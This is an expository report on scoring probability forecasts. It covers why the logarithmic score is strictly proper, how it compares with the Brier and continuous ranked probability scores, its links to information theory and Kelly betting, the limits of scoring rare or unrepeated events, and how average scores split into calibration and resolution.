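# Logarithmic scoring of forecasts of rare and unrepeated events

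## What does it mean to score a probability forecast?

The logarithmic score, or log score, is a formula for grading probability forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. It is one of a family of formulas that statisticians call scoring rules. These grew out of weather forecasting around 1950, and economists, psychologists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments now use them too.

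Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. We could mark a flat prediction of "rain" as true or false, but a 70% forecast allows for both rain and a dry day, so neither outcome makes it simply right or wrong. We can only score it, and the score has to depend on both the stated probability and whether it rained.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probability forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. It lists everything that might happen and gives each possibility a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, one probability is enough because it determines the other, and the outcome is written as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting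 and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe two purposes for such rules. Before the event, a rule should encourage the forecaster to think carefully and be honest. Afterwards, it measures how good the forecast was and lets people rank competing forecasters.

### Two scores for one forecast

For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p, the log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 70% forecast of rain scores ln 0.7, or about −0.36, if it rains, and ln 0.3, or about −1.20, if it stays dry. Scores range from minus infinity, for a forecaster who gave no chance to what happened, to a best possible score of 0, for one who gave it 100%.

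The Brier score, the main alternative to the log score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For the same forecast, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong, so lower is better.

Neither number means much without a comparison. A forecaster who says 50% gets a log score of −0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it rains. The 70% forecaster's log score is about 0.34 higher than that if it rains and about 0.51 lower if it does not.

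The literature has no settled convention for whether a higher score is better or worse. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, while most recent work puts a minus sign in front of the logarithm and treats the result as a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel, who use penalties, say "loss function" would be a better name for such a rule, but they keep the usual term because it is too well established to change. In this report, log scores are rewards that are always zero or negative, and higher is better. The Brier score is a penalty, as is usual, so lower is better.

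The base of the logarithm varies too. Natural logarithms give scores in nats and base-2 logarithms give scores in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Meteorologists often reverse the sign of the base-2 score and call it "ignorance", as Roulston defines it in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*. The 70% forecast scores −0.36 nats, or −0.51 bits, when it rains. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't change how forecasters rank.

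The log and Brier scores can disagree even about a single event if it has more than two possible outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gets the better log score, −0.60 against −0.69, because they gave the win a higher probability. The Brier score for three outcomes adds up the squared errors on all of them (MacKay halves the total), and a lower score is better. On this score the first forecaster does slightly better, with 0.19 against 0.20, because they spread their error over two wrong outcomes while the second put 45% on one. MacKay finds it "rather unfair" to mark people on outcomes that did not occur.

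That particular disagreement doesn't arise for yes-or-no events, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. But the rules can still rank people differently over a long run of forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters, even with unlimited data.

### Why the score cannot simply be the probability

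The linear score is simpler than both formulas, but it is a bad way to score forecasts. It is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so a forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it does not. This may seem natural if a good forecast is one that gave a high probability to what happened.

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and is wondering what number q to announce. With probability 0.7 it rains and the score is q; with probability 0.3 it stays dry and the score is 1 − q. The expected score, meaning the average of the two weighted by the forecaster's own beliefs, is

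0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The expected score rises steadily with q. An honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, and a report of 100% has one of 0.70, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, includes the general case as an exercise, in which students show that anyone who believes the chance is above one half should report 1 and anyone who believes it is below should report 0. Someone who thinks rain is 51% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely would therefore both report 100%, and a reader couldn't tell their beliefs apart.

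The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes 70%, for four possible reports.

| Reported chance of rain | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The same problem arises when the forecast concerns a quantity such as temperature. Here the forecaster states a probability density, which is probability per degree, and the linear score is the density at the temperature that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery, who reject the rule "despite its intuitive appeal", compare a bell curve with a flat distribution over a narrow range. Suppose the forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of one degree. Reporting that belief gives an expected linear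 score of about 0.28. Reporting a flat distribution from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees instead raises the expected score to about 0.38, although the forecaster believes the temperature will probably fall outside that range. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, show that the rule also favours a narrow spike for beliefs that don't follow a bell curve, as long as the spike is placed where the forecaster's real density is high.

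A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. If S(q, 1) is the score for reporting q when the event happens and S(q, 0) the score when it does not, and higher is better, a proper rule satisfies

p S(p, 1) + (1 − p) S(p, 0) ≥ p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0)

for every belief p and every report q. Strict propriety adds that the two sides are equal only when q = p. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) puts it more briefly: under a proper rule, "honesty is the best policy".

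The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p. For the forecaster in the table, the expected penalty is 0.21 plus the square of the gap between report and belief. The log score is also strictly proper, though the proof is different.

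*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. In its reward form, the score is 1 if the outcome that the forecast called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 from reporting 70%, and the same from reporting 51% or 99%. A forecaster scored this way has no reason to lie, but also no reason to report the exact probability they believe.

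Bröcker and Smith argue that a scoring rule should be proper even when the forecasts come from a computer model and no one is trying to exploit the rule, and their argument seems right. Suppose the first of any two forecasts describes the chances correctly. Under an improper rule, the second may still have the better expected score, so the rule contradicts itself. The argument doesn't require a "true" probability to exist in the world, because it uses only what each forecast implies about its own score and the other's.

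Propriety concerns only the expected score, so a forecaster who wants something else may still misreport. The mathematics department at York has run prediction tournaments for football championships since 2010. MacKay led the first with a few games to go and, to protect the lead, switched to probabilities much more cautious than the calculated ones. A player in second or third place has the opposite temptation, to announce bold probabilities in the hope of catching up. Prizes for first place and bonuses for passing a threshold are not proportional to the score, so they undo the scoring rule's incentive to report honestly.

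### Weather forecasts and the first scoring rules

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a squared-error formula meant to stop forecasters from gaming their scores, which they had been doing before there was a theory of how to prevent it. Brier was a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, where arguments about how to score forecasts had gone on for more than half a century. Brier complained that a forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Forecasters called choosing a forecast for its score "hedging" or "playing the system".

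The paper works through ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Someone who knew only the overall frequency of rain and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Both scores are twice what today's yes-or-no version would give, because Brier added the errors on rain and on no rain. The Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and some of the forecasters objected. Brier attributed much of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

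The logarithmic score followed two years later. *Rational Decisions* (Good 1992, a reprint of a 1952 paper) suggested it as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory, the mathematics of messages and codes. According to Bröcker and Smith, Good even proposed that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with its log score. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, and the word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Both the Brier score and the log score remain in everyday use. Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public forecast world events, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

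### Calibration and resolution

Brier also looked at how often it rained after each kind of forecast in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained about 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, and only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. Rain was more common after higher forecasts, but the highest forecasts were much too high.

A set of forecasts is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For snow forecasts, this means that it snows on 90% of the days given a 90% chance of snow, and likewise for the other stated probabilities. Calibration is a property of the set, so a single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

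A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30 days in every 100, one forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 90% on 20 of the days, of which 18 turn out wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The first lacks resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the cases in which the event is likely from those in which it is not. The second therefore has a better average log score, −0.40 compared with −0.61. A score can also be split into parts that measure calibration and resolution separately.

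### Rare events and unrepeated events

All of these comparisons require an archive of forecasts and outcomes. Bröcker and Smith say that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully, and that how far a result can be trusted depends on the size of the archive, whichever score one uses. An archive can be inadequate in two ways, which discussions of catastrophe often conflate.

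A rare event is one that seldom occurs in a series of similar trials. For large earthquakes in a given region, each day is a trial, and a forecaster can issue a probability for each one. If the daily chance is one in a million, an earthquake will occur on average about once every 2,700 years. Waiting longer or pooling the records of many regions provides more occurrences.

An unrepeated event has no such series, and it need not be improbable. In July 1969, someone might reasonably have given the first crewed Moon landing an even chance of success. There were no earlier attempts from which to calculate a frequency, and later landings could not count as further trials of the first. A forecaster's record can still include that forecast alongside forecasts of quite different events, but waiting longer will not produce a frequency for the first landing.

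Human extinction raises both difficulties. Year by year, it resembles a rare event, since it might have happened in any of many past years and did not. It is also unrepeated, because it can happen only once and there is no earlier case to count. A forecaster who gives it a 1% chance over the coming century would score −0.01 if humanity survives and −4.6 if it does not. Unlike the scores for forecasts of earthquakes or Moon landings, the second score could never be recorded, because nobody would be left to record it.

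## Why take the logarithm of the probability?

Under the linear score, each extra point of probability on the outcome that happens adds the same amount, so a forecaster who thinks an outcome is more likely than not expects to score best by forecasting 100%. To reward honesty, a rule has to add less for each further point. With the log score, raising the forecast for what happened from 10% to 20% adds 0.69, but adding another 0.69 requires a rise from 20% to 40%, and the next 0.69 requires a rise from 40% to 80%. This is the rate of decline at which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe.

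### The honest report and the cost of any other

Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The expected log score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of ln q is 1/q, so a small increase in the report changes the expected score at the rate

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the derivative has the same sign as p − q. Raising the report q improves the expected score while q is below the belief p and worsens it once q is above p, so the only maximum is at q = p. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* confirms this with the second derivative, which is negative throughout. If the forecaster is certain, only one of the two terms in the expected score remains, and it is highest when the report is equally certain.

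With many possible outcomes, the easiest method is to compare any report directly with the honest one. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the forecaster's beliefs and q₁, q₂ and so on the reported probabilities. The expected score is Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. An honest forecaster expects Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The loss from misreporting is the difference,

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The log score is strictly proper if this quantity is positive for every dishonest report.

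The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln x is never more than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Put x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiply by pᵢ and add up:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The left-hand side is the relative entropy with its sign reversed, so the relative entropy is at least zero. It is zero only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every outcome. Outcomes that the forecaster thinks impossible drop out of the sum, but the argument still holds because the remaining reported probabilities add up to at most 1. The same result holds for densities, with integrals in place of sums.

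If someone believes a football team has a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, reporting 40%, 40% and 20% instead worsens their expected logarithmic score by 0.025 nats. Reporting 98%, 1% and 1% worsens it by 1.28 nats, about fifty times as much.

Even an honest forecaster expects a score below zero, unless they are certain. That expected score, Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is the negative of the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. This loss is unavoidable given the forecaster's uncertainty, and misreporting adds to it. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of −0.61. Reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score by another 0.15, to the −0.76 in the earlier table.

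Waghmare and Ziegel show that every proper rule has its own entropy and its own measure of loss. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score's loss is the squared gap between belief and report, which stays the same if the two are swapped. The logarithmic score's loss is relative entropy, which is not symmetric. Reporting 90% when one believes 70% gives an expected loss of 0.15, while the reverse gives 0.12.

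*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) explains the logarithm with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and you find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the range, each answer doubles the probability you give to the true number, and ten doublings take you from 1/1,024 to certainty. Each doubling is one bit of information. You could start with a riskier question, such as whether the number is above 256. A "no" would give you two bits, but a "yes" is three times as likely and gives only 0.415, so the average is 0.81 bits, less than the one bit you get from halving.

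A forecaster who gave rain a 25% chance and then sees rain has learned two bits, because their probability for rain has doubled twice, from 25% to 100%. The log score, in base 2 and with its sign reversed, is the number of bits the forecaster lacked before seeing the outcome. As McCutcheon notes, the less a forecaster learns from the outcome, the more they knew beforehand.

### The uniqueness theorem

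The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Many scoring rules are strictly proper, including the log score and the Brier score, but if there are three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that is also local, apart from a change of unit and an added constant.

A short proof works for smooth rules. Let f(x) be the score for having given probability x to what happened. Starting from an honest report, the forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability from one outcome, with probability p₂, to another, with probability p₁. Per unit moved, the expected score changes by

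p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂),

where f′ is the slope of f. Under a proper rule this must be zero, since otherwise a small shift one way or the other would beat honesty. So p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂).

With a third outcome to take up the rest of the probability, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so x f′(x) has the same value for every x between 0 and 1. (Two outcomes in the same forecast can't have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, but x f′(x) is equal at both numbers because each can be paired with 0.1.) If that value is c, the slope of f is c/x, so f(x) must be c ln x plus a constant. Higher scores are better, so c is positive.

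The theorem does not apply when there are only two outcomes. Their probabilities are x and 1 − x, so propriety requires only that x f′(x) equal (1 − x) f′(1 − x), and many functions meet that condition. The Brier score with its sign reversed, −(1 − x)², is one of them, since both sides equal 2x(1 − x). Every scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is also local, because one probability determines the other. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score for a single yes-or-no question.

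In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) credits the theorem to Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill, who published it in 1966. They were studying tests in which students assign a probability to each possible answer. They had doubts about using the log score in practice, because a student who assigned the right answer a probability of zero would score minus infinity.

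José Bernardo reached the theorem through his work on the design of experiments. Scientists are supposed to choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but they seldom know how much their results will be worth, so some choose the one expected to yield the most information. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) showed that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a reasonable constraint on the utility function. By the theorem, a smooth, proper and local reward for reporting a probability distribution must be logarithmic, and the expected gain from an experiment is then Shannon's measure of information.

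Both versions assumed that the rule is smooth, so a rule with jumps or corners might also have been proper and local. McCutcheon ruled this out by proving that if the score always rises with the probability given to the actual outcome, and honesty is strictly best, then the rule has a definite slope at every probability between 0 and 1. The proof compares the honest report with reports that shift a little probability among three outcomes. These comparisons put upper and lower limits on the slope over a short interval, and the limits converge as the interval shrinks.

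This argument also requires at least three possible outcomes. McCutcheon gives a rule for yes-or-no questions that has jumps and is still strictly proper. It takes the Brier penalty and adds 3 if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability below one third, 1 if the probability was between one third and two thirds, and nothing if it was higher. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects an extra penalty of 0.6 for reporting a probability below one third, 1 for one between one third and two thirds, and 2.4 for one above two thirds. The expected extra penalty is lowest in the range that contains the forecaster's belief, and within that range the Brier penalty favours reporting the exact belief.

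### Adding up scores over several questions

A forecaster's answers to several yes-or-no questions together imply a single forecast with more than two outcomes, and logarithmic scoring gives the same total either way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to A, and a 20% chance to B if A happens. This implies a 10% chance of both. If both happen, the two forecasts score ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 0.2 = −1.61, for a total of −2.30. The single forecast of 10% also scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. The totals agree because probabilities multiply along a chain of events, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

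The Brier score does not have this property. The two steps give penalties of 0.25 and 0.64, or 0.89 in total, while the single 10% forecast gives 0.81.

The equality holds only if both methods record what happened in the same detail. If A fails, the forecast of A scores ln 0.5 and the forecast of B given A is not scored. A one-step forecast gets the same score if its possible outcomes are "A and B", "A without B" and "no A". If its only outcomes are "both happened" and "not both", it scores ln 0.9, because "A without B" and "no A" are counted as one outcome.

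MacKay calls the log score the only score that respects conditional probability in this way. If a score f depends only on the probability of what happened, then it must satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), where x is the probability of one event and y is the probability of the next event given the first. The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are logarithms. This argument applies to yes-or-no questions, provided that the score should not depend on how someone divides up a series of events.

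McCutcheon shows that the way a forecast is divided into questions can decide who wins under the Brier score. Suppose Carla gives rain a 50% chance in New York and 50% in Tokyo, while Dan gives it one third in New York and 80% in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. The table shows their scores when each city is a separate question and the two scores are added, and when the four possible combinations of wet and dry are treated as one question.

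| | Carla | Dan | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, two cities added (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.48 | Dan |
| Brier score, four combinations (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.84 | Carla |
| Log score, either way (higher is better) | −1.39 | −1.32 | Dan |

Another way to divide the question is to ask first whether the two cities have the same weather and then ask about New York. This changes Dan's Brier total to 0.47 but leaves his log score at −1.32.

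The difference also matters in practice for large problems. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results, more than nine billion billion. Under the log score, a forecaster can give a probability for each match as it comes up, and the sum of the 63 scores is the score for the whole set of results. The Brier score for the whole set requires a probability for every set that didn't occur. Adding up the Brier scores for the 63 matches is also a proper rule, but it can rank forecasters differently from the Brier score for the whole tournament.

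Additivity also bears on the asymmetry of relative entropy, which the economist Reinhard Selten thought unfair. Selten argued in 1998 that if one of two theories is right and the other wrong, the loss should be the same whichever is right. Only the Brier score satisfies both this requirement and three other axioms. McCutcheon replies with an example of two forecasters who each make one mistake. One gives 50% to an event whose true probability is 25%, and the other gives 25% to an independent event whose true probability is 50%. They are equally wrong by both Selten's standard and the Brier score.

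Now suppose each forecaster also gives the correct probability for the event that the other got wrong, and we score each on the four combined outcomes. Neither has made a new mistake, but their expected Brier losses, which were equal before, are now 0.063 and 0.078. Their expected log losses were already unequal, at 0.131 and 0.144, and adding the correct forecasts doesn't change them. The Brier score still has Selten's symmetry on the combined outcomes, since swapping a forecast with the true probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. But the two forecasters' losses are no longer equal, so the symmetry is a weak reason to prefer the Brier score.

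### Log scores as winnings

A difference in log scores can also be measured in money. Suppose a bookmaker thinks rain has a 50% chance and offers fair odds on that basis, so a winning bet returns twice the stake. A bettor with $100 thinks the chance is 70% and splits the money accordingly, betting $70 on rain and $30 on dry weather. The bettor finishes with $140 if it rains and $60 if it stays dry.

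Fair odds on an outcome to which the bookmaker gives probability r return 1/r for each unit staked. A bettor who gives the outcome probability q, and stakes that share of their money on it, multiplies their wealth by q/r if it happens. This ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities for what happened is called the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm, ln q − ln r, is the difference between their log scores. In the example, the 70% forecast beats a 50% forecast by ln 1.4 = 0.34 if the event happens and trails it by 0.51 if it doesn't, since ln 0.6 = −0.51. Over a series of bets, wealth is multiplied by each ratio in turn, so the difference in total log score is the logarithm of the bettor's final wealth divided by their starting wealth.

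Kelly worked out the theory at Bell Labs in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who receives tips over an imperfect communication line and can bet at fair odds. The maximum exponential growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the line transmits information. Kelly then extended the result to arbitrary odds.

Strict propriety is the reason the bettor should divide the money honestly. If the true probabilities are pᵢ, the expected growth per bet is Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), which is largest when qᵢ = pᵢ. A bettor who is right about the 70% chance of rain and bets at even odds gains an average of 0.082 nats per bet. After 100 such bets, with rain on 70 of the days, their money has grown about 3,700-fold.

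The bettor could instead put everything on rain each time. This gives a higher expected amount of money, with a multiplier of 1.4 per bet compared with 1.16 for the honest division, but the bettor loses everything on the first dry day. The linear score rewards this exaggeration because it corresponds to expected money, while the log score corresponds to expected growth.

MacKay warns that this way of betting is risky in practice, because bettors who overestimate their advantage lose quickly. Suppose a bettor thinks the chance of rain is 90% when it is really 70%. They are right that the bookmaker's 50% is too low, but if they divide their money 90 to 10 and it rains on 70 days out of 100, they end with less than a thousandth of what they started with. The 90% report also has a worse expected log score than the 50% report, at −0.76 compared with −0.69. A common precaution is to bet only a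 fixed fraction of the amount given by Kelly's rule.

### Should probability given to other outcomes count?

The uniqueness theorem supports the log score only if scores should be local, and critics object that a local score ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to the truth. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. A narrow forecast gave 20% to 20 degrees, 40% to 19 and 40% to 21. A wide forecast also gave 20% to 20 degrees, but 40% to 10 and 40% to 30. Both have a log score of −1.61, although the narrow forecast put all its probability within a degree of the truth. If the wide forecast had given 21% to 20 degrees, it would have scored better than the narrow one.

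The continuous ranked probability score takes distance into account. At every possible threshold, it compares the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below that threshold with what happened, and squares the difference. It then adds up these squared differences, which are in effect Brier scores, over all thresholds. Lower is better, and the narrow forecast gets 0.32 degrees while the wide forecast gets 3.2. Waghmare and Ziegel say this is the most popular score in meteorology for quantities such as temperature. It is strictly proper, and it also works for forecasts that are lists of simulated outcomes and have no density.

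Over many days, the log score does reward nearness. If temperatures usually fall close to 20 degrees, the narrow forecast will score −0.92 whenever the reading is 19 or 21, while the wide forecast assigned those readings zero probability. A single day provides only one reading, so the objection is strongest for events that will not be repeated.

A score based on distance also depends on the scale used to measure distance. Someone forecasting the size of an epidemic might count cases, so that the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 matters as much as the difference between 10,000 and 11,000, or count doublings, which makes the first difference much larger. The continuous ranked probability score can rank two forecasters differently depending on this choice. The difference between their log scores stays the same, because changing the scale multiplies both forecasters' densities at the outcome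 by the same factor.

*Proper local scoring rules* describes a large class of rules between strictly local ones and those that use the whole forecast. These rules use the density at the outcome together with its slope, curvature and higher derivatives there. Multiplying the density by a constant does not change the score, which is useful in statistics when the constant is hard to compute. For the same reason, the rules do not measure how much probability the forecast gave to what happened, so they are poor substitutes for the log score in judging a forecaster.

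McCutcheon defends strict locality with two arguments. One is based on how evidence supports theories. If several theories give different probabilities for an observation, the observation supports each theory in proportion to the probability it gave. McCutcheon thinks the most accurate forecast should be the one the evidence supports most, which requires the score to depend only on the probability the forecast gave to what was observed. Bickel makes a similar point about weighing one expert against another. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks accuracy and support are different things. Selten accepted that the log score has this connection with evidence but still rejected the score, mainly because of how it treats very small probabilities.

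The other argument, which is harder to answer, is that under a rule that is not local, people's scores will depend on forecasts that no one has tested. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both may be biased. Amy and Beatrice each give heads a 70% chance. Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing six, so she gives 10% to "tails, then six" and 20% to "tails, then another number". Beatrice thinks the chance of a six is one half, so she gives 15% to each. The coin lands heads. The Brier score over the three outcomes is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Beatrice does better, even though they made the same forecast for the coin and nobody rolled the die.

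The philosopher James M. Joyce once defended a principle that requires this result: if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Amy's forecast and its mirror image, with 20% on a six and 10% on another number, are equally inaccurate when the coin lands heads, and Beatrice's lies halfway between them. Joyce's reason was that randomly nudging a person's probabilities up or down should count as harmful. McCutcheon agrees about nudges to the probability of what actually happened, which lower the expected log score. But nudges that only move probability between two false outcomes don't take the person further from the truth. Joyce later treated the principle as optional.

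Amy's extra penalty under the Brier score gives her no reason to be dishonest, because by her own beliefs her honest report has the best expected score. Supporters of the Brier score can say that a proper rule has to be fair on average over everything that might happen, so the penalty is not a judgment about the die. But this does not explain why the penalty measures accuracy.

A better reply is that the example works because the coin and the die are unrelated, whereas the possible temperatures on a given day are related. A reading of 20 degrees is evidence that 19 degrees was a more realistic possibility than 30, so it bears on the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to other temperatures. McCutcheon could answer that this evidence comes from knowledge of how temperatures behave, which a scoring rule should not assume. But a person judging a single forecast usually has such knowledge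 and good reason to use it. Locality seems right for outcomes with no natural order, such as the winner of an election, but more doubtful for quantities.

In practice, the choice of rule often makes little difference to how forecasters rank, though it can matter more when there are fewer forecasts. Bickel studied five years of exams at Stanford University, in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. Ranking the students by total log score or by total Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.991, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For individual questions, the correlation was sometimes as low as 0.906. In an older experiment, 72 people forecast share prices with five possible outcomes, and the correlations in single sessions ranged from 0.768 to 0.938.

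### Rules for particular decisions

People also use forecasts to make decisions, and the probability given to something that didn't happen can then cost them money. Suppose a town council can grit its roads for £10,000, and snow on ungritted roads would cost it £100,000. It should grit if the chance of snow is above 10%. One forecast gives 60% to dry weather, 39% to rain and 1% to snow. Another gives 65%, 15% and 20%. The weather stays dry, so the second forecast has the better log score, but a council that followed it would have spent £10,000 for nothing.

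The council could score forecasts by the cost of acting on them. This rule is proper because a forecaster expects the council's costs to be lowest when it acts on the probabilities the forecaster believes. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules*, note that every statistical decision problem produces a proper scoring rule in this way. The council's rule isn't strictly proper, since an 11% chance of snow and a 95% chance lead to the same action and so get the same score. It also wouldn't suit a council with different costs, which might rank the same forecasts differently.

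The log score corresponds to a decision of this kind, made by Kelly's bettor, who divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and reinvests the payout. The council doesn't face that decision. If it knows its costs, it has good reason to use them in choosing between forecasters, but a forecaster who publishes probabilities for people with many different uses has no single set of costs to use.

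## How does the logarithmic score judge calibration?

When readers use a forecaster's probabilities in many different ways, the forecaster can at least try to be calibrated, which helps all of them. But a calibrated forecaster may still lack resolution, like the one who said 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days. The log score depends on both calibration and resolution, and a short calculation separates them.

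That forecaster, whom we can call Ella, has an average log score of −0.611. Frank, who forecasts in the same town, says 60% on a third of the days and 15% on the rest. It rains on 60% of the first group and 15% of the second, so he is perfectly calibrated too. He averages −0.673 on the days when he says 60% and −0.423 on the others, or −0.506 overall. If Ella took bets at fair odds based on her 30% forecast, Frank's money would grow by 0.105 nats a day, doubling about once a week.

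### Splitting the average score

To see where the difference comes from, group the days by forecast. In one group, the forecaster says q, and it rains on a fraction f of the days. The average log score in the group is

f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q).

This is also the expected score of someone who believes f and reports q. It therefore equals −H(f) − D(f, q), where H(f) is the entropy of f and D(f, q) is the relative entropy, the loss from reporting q when f is right. If the group makes up a share w of all days, the average over the whole record is

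−Σ w H(f) − Σ w D(f, q).

The second sum is zero for a calibrated forecaster, because q equals f in every group.

The first sum can be split further by bringing in the base rate b, which is the overall frequency of rain. Someone who says b every day averages −H(b) over the whole record and −H(f) − D(f, b) within each group. The group averages have to combine to give the overall average, so H(b) = Σ w H(f) + Σ w D(f, b). Substituting this for the first sum gives

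average log score = −H(b) + Σ w D(f, b) − Σ w D(f, q).

The first term is the uncertainty of the base rate, which is the same for everyone forecasting the same days. The second is resolution, which increases as the frequency of rain differs more between the forecaster's groups. The third is miscalibration, the penalty for giving a group the wrong probability.

Two more forecasters show the effect of the last term. Grace and Henry sort the days as Frank does, but their probabilities are too extreme. Frank says 60% and 15%, Grace says 80% and 10%, and Henry says 90% and 5%.

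| Forecaster | Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 30% | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Frank | 60% or 15% | 0.611 | 0.105 | 0 | −0.506 |
| Grace | 80% or 10% | 0.611 | 0.105 | 0.043 | −0.549 |
| Henry | 90% or 5% | 0.611 | 0.105 | 0.151 | −0.657 |

Grace is miscalibrated but still scores better than Ella, who is perfectly calibrated. Henry knows as much as Frank about which days will be wet, but his exaggeration hurts his score more than his knowledge helps it, so he would score better by saying 30% every day.

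Meteorologists have long split the Brier score in the same way, with b(1 − b) as the uncertainty and average squared gaps in place of the relative entropies. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* (Weijs, van Nooijen and van de Giesen, 2010) presented the version for the log score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score can be split this way, for any finite number of outcomes.

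Hughes and Topp (2015), in *Probabilistic Forecasts*, applied both versions to 346 real forecasts of rain from Finland. It rained on 81 of the days, so the uncertainty was 0.544. Resolution was 0.168 and miscalibration 0.071, for an average log score of −0.447. The forecasters used eleven different probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and it rained less often than they said at every one. When they said 60%, for example, it rained on 6 days out of 22. Most of the measured miscalibration is not due to chance, since exactly correct probabilities would have shown only about 0.016 in a record of this length.

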